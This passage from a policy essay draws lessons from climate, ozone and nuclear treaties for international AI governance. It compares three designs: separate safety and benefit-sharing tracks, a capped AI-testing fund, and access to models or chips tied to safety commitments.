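Several writers conclude that governments should act before scientists agree on the risk. Perlo notes that the parties to the climate treaty opened talks on binding targets in Berlin in 1995, years before scientific consensus on human-caused warming was at its strongest, and wants governments to start drafting AI rules without waiting for consensus either. Schwab, in *Governing the Unprecedented*, points out that governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol within two years and warns that they may have only years to take precautions on AI.

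Neither writer considers that starting early can fix terms that are hard to change later. The Berlin meeting also decided that developing countries would take on no new commitments, and governments spent the next twenty years trying to undo that decision. Perlo does see the danger in the exemption itself, and blames Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify. Early talks on AI would be safer if drafters made it easy to revise each party's obligations.

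Other writers want to copy the form of the Paris Agreement. Palacio proposes combining its regular updates and broad participation with the kind of verification used in nuclear treaties. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* recommends phased obligations, allowances for developing countries, technical assistance, and separate arrangements for different areas of AI.

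The Paris Agreement ended a dispute over targets by letting each government choose its own. That works less well for AI. Other countries' emissions cuts still reduce warming when one country sets a weak target, but a single dangerous model trained under one country's weak limits could harm everyone, whatever the other countries had promised. The Harvard International Review says that political pressure is a weak substitute for enforcement, because governments may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It reports that most experts who compare the two subjects propose a scientific panel like the one on climate change instead of a treaty. A panel could help governments agree about the risk, but it could not limit the training of dangerous models.

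Two other comparisons draw attention away from the rich–poor divide. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* names the failure of global cooperation, typified by climate, as only one of three obstacles to regulating AI. The others are the shift of power from governments to companies and states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* likens policies for spreading AI's benefits to those that protect communities from climate change and the energy transition. These policies also redistribute, but they do so within countries, like the support coal regions needed, and diplomats can't negotiate them in a treaty.

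### Separate tracks for safety and sharing

Under the first of three designs, governments would negotiate safety limits and benefit sharing separately, and the limits would take effect even if the talks on sharing stalled. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked roughly this way, since members had to forgo nuclear weapons whether or not they were satisfied with the technology they received. The Shenzhen understanding is a smaller example, because the two presidents reached it without waiting for their tariff deal.

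The climate talks show how negotiating subjects separately can fail. From 2007 governments had one track for Kyoto targets and another for a wider agreement, but they still judged each by what was happening in the other. Separate talks change little if a government can withhold its signature in one until it gets what it wants in the other. To prevent this, drafters would have to let the safety agreement enter into force on its own, after ratification by the few states it needs most, which is easier for AI than for climate.

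The talks on sharing might then stall. Leading states would already have the limits they wanted, and poorer ones would have little left to bargain with, as happened after rich countries won the right to choose their own payments under Article 9.1. If governments without frontier AI expected this, they might refuse to help enforce the limits. That would not prevent a first deal between the United States and China, but it could make a later one harder to extend to other countries.

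ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese government as saying that their new dialogue will cover AI's "risks and benefits". Discussing both in one forum does no harm while the governments are only exchanging views. The order in which they take up the two subjects would start to matter if either government made progress on one a condition for progress on the other.

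### A small fund with a cap and a formula

The ozone fund is the best evidence that payment can strengthen a treaty, and its fixed budget and its rule that ties payments to the cost of complying are easy to copy for AI testing. If 60 governments each needed a team of 20 people, at $150,000 a person per year, plus $2 million a year of computing time, each team would cost $5 million a year. All 60 teams would cost $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years, which is close to the roughly $1 billion that governments agreed on for the ozone fund in 2023.

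The formula would be more complicated than the one for refrigerator factories, because a testing team needs funding every year while a factory converts once. It would also leave out what countries would lose by forgoing frontier AI, which nobody can estimate well. The fund could pay for Ghana to check AI systems, but it could not pay China enough to stop building them. It could therefore help bring more countries into an existing agreement, but would do little to get one started.

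The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a permit market for frontier AI, similar to the EU's carbon market. The EU caps emissions and makes companies hold tradable permits, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47% since 2005. Auctioning AI permits could fund AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies. Donor parliaments would not have to approve the money each year, a requirement that has contributed to late climate payments. But the revenue would rise and fall with the permit price, and prices in the EU scheme crashed early on because governments had issued too many permits.

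Governments would also have to decide who gets the permits. Dividing them between the United States and China by their shares of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, about 75% and 15%, would give the United States 83%. Dividing them by population would give it about 20%. If these are the rival deals in Fearon's formula, the gap is 0.63 and the average wait is about nine years at a cost of 0.5 for each state, or three years at a cost of 2. A scheme meant to pay for benefit sharing could therefore stall over how to divide permits between the two leading states before it raised any money for poorer ones.

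### Access tied to safety commitments

In the third design, countries would get models, computing time or chips only while they met safety commitments. This reverses the order in Article 4.7 of the climate convention, which makes developing countries' action depend on developed countries' money. Late payment then becomes a reason to delay the cuts. Under the third design, a country that stopped cooperating would lose access, and the safety rules would stay in force for everyone else.

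The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and the nuclear exporters' demand for inspections both used this order. But the exporters later exempted India, and leading AI states would be similarly tempted to excuse a useful partner. The United States and China already offer access in return for political and commercial support, so a safety condition would have to compete with those aims.

This design suits countries that want advanced AI and are not close to building it. Supervised cloud access would keep the misuse risk fairly low, and the giver could offer it quickly. The design would have much less influence on China, which is developing its own chips and models. Also, if countries with more to give up received larger benefits, a government might start an ambitious AI programme partly to improve its bargaining position.

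The main weakness is trust, because a country that lost access might not be able to tell whether the provider was punishing a breach or pursuing a trade dispute. Drafters could list the grounds for withdrawal and let an outside body decide whether one applied. They could also require a notice period, so that a hospital relying on a diagnostic model would not lose it overnight. A government that had watched the United States tighten limits on rented computing power the week of the Shenzhen summit would have good reason to insist on both safeguards.
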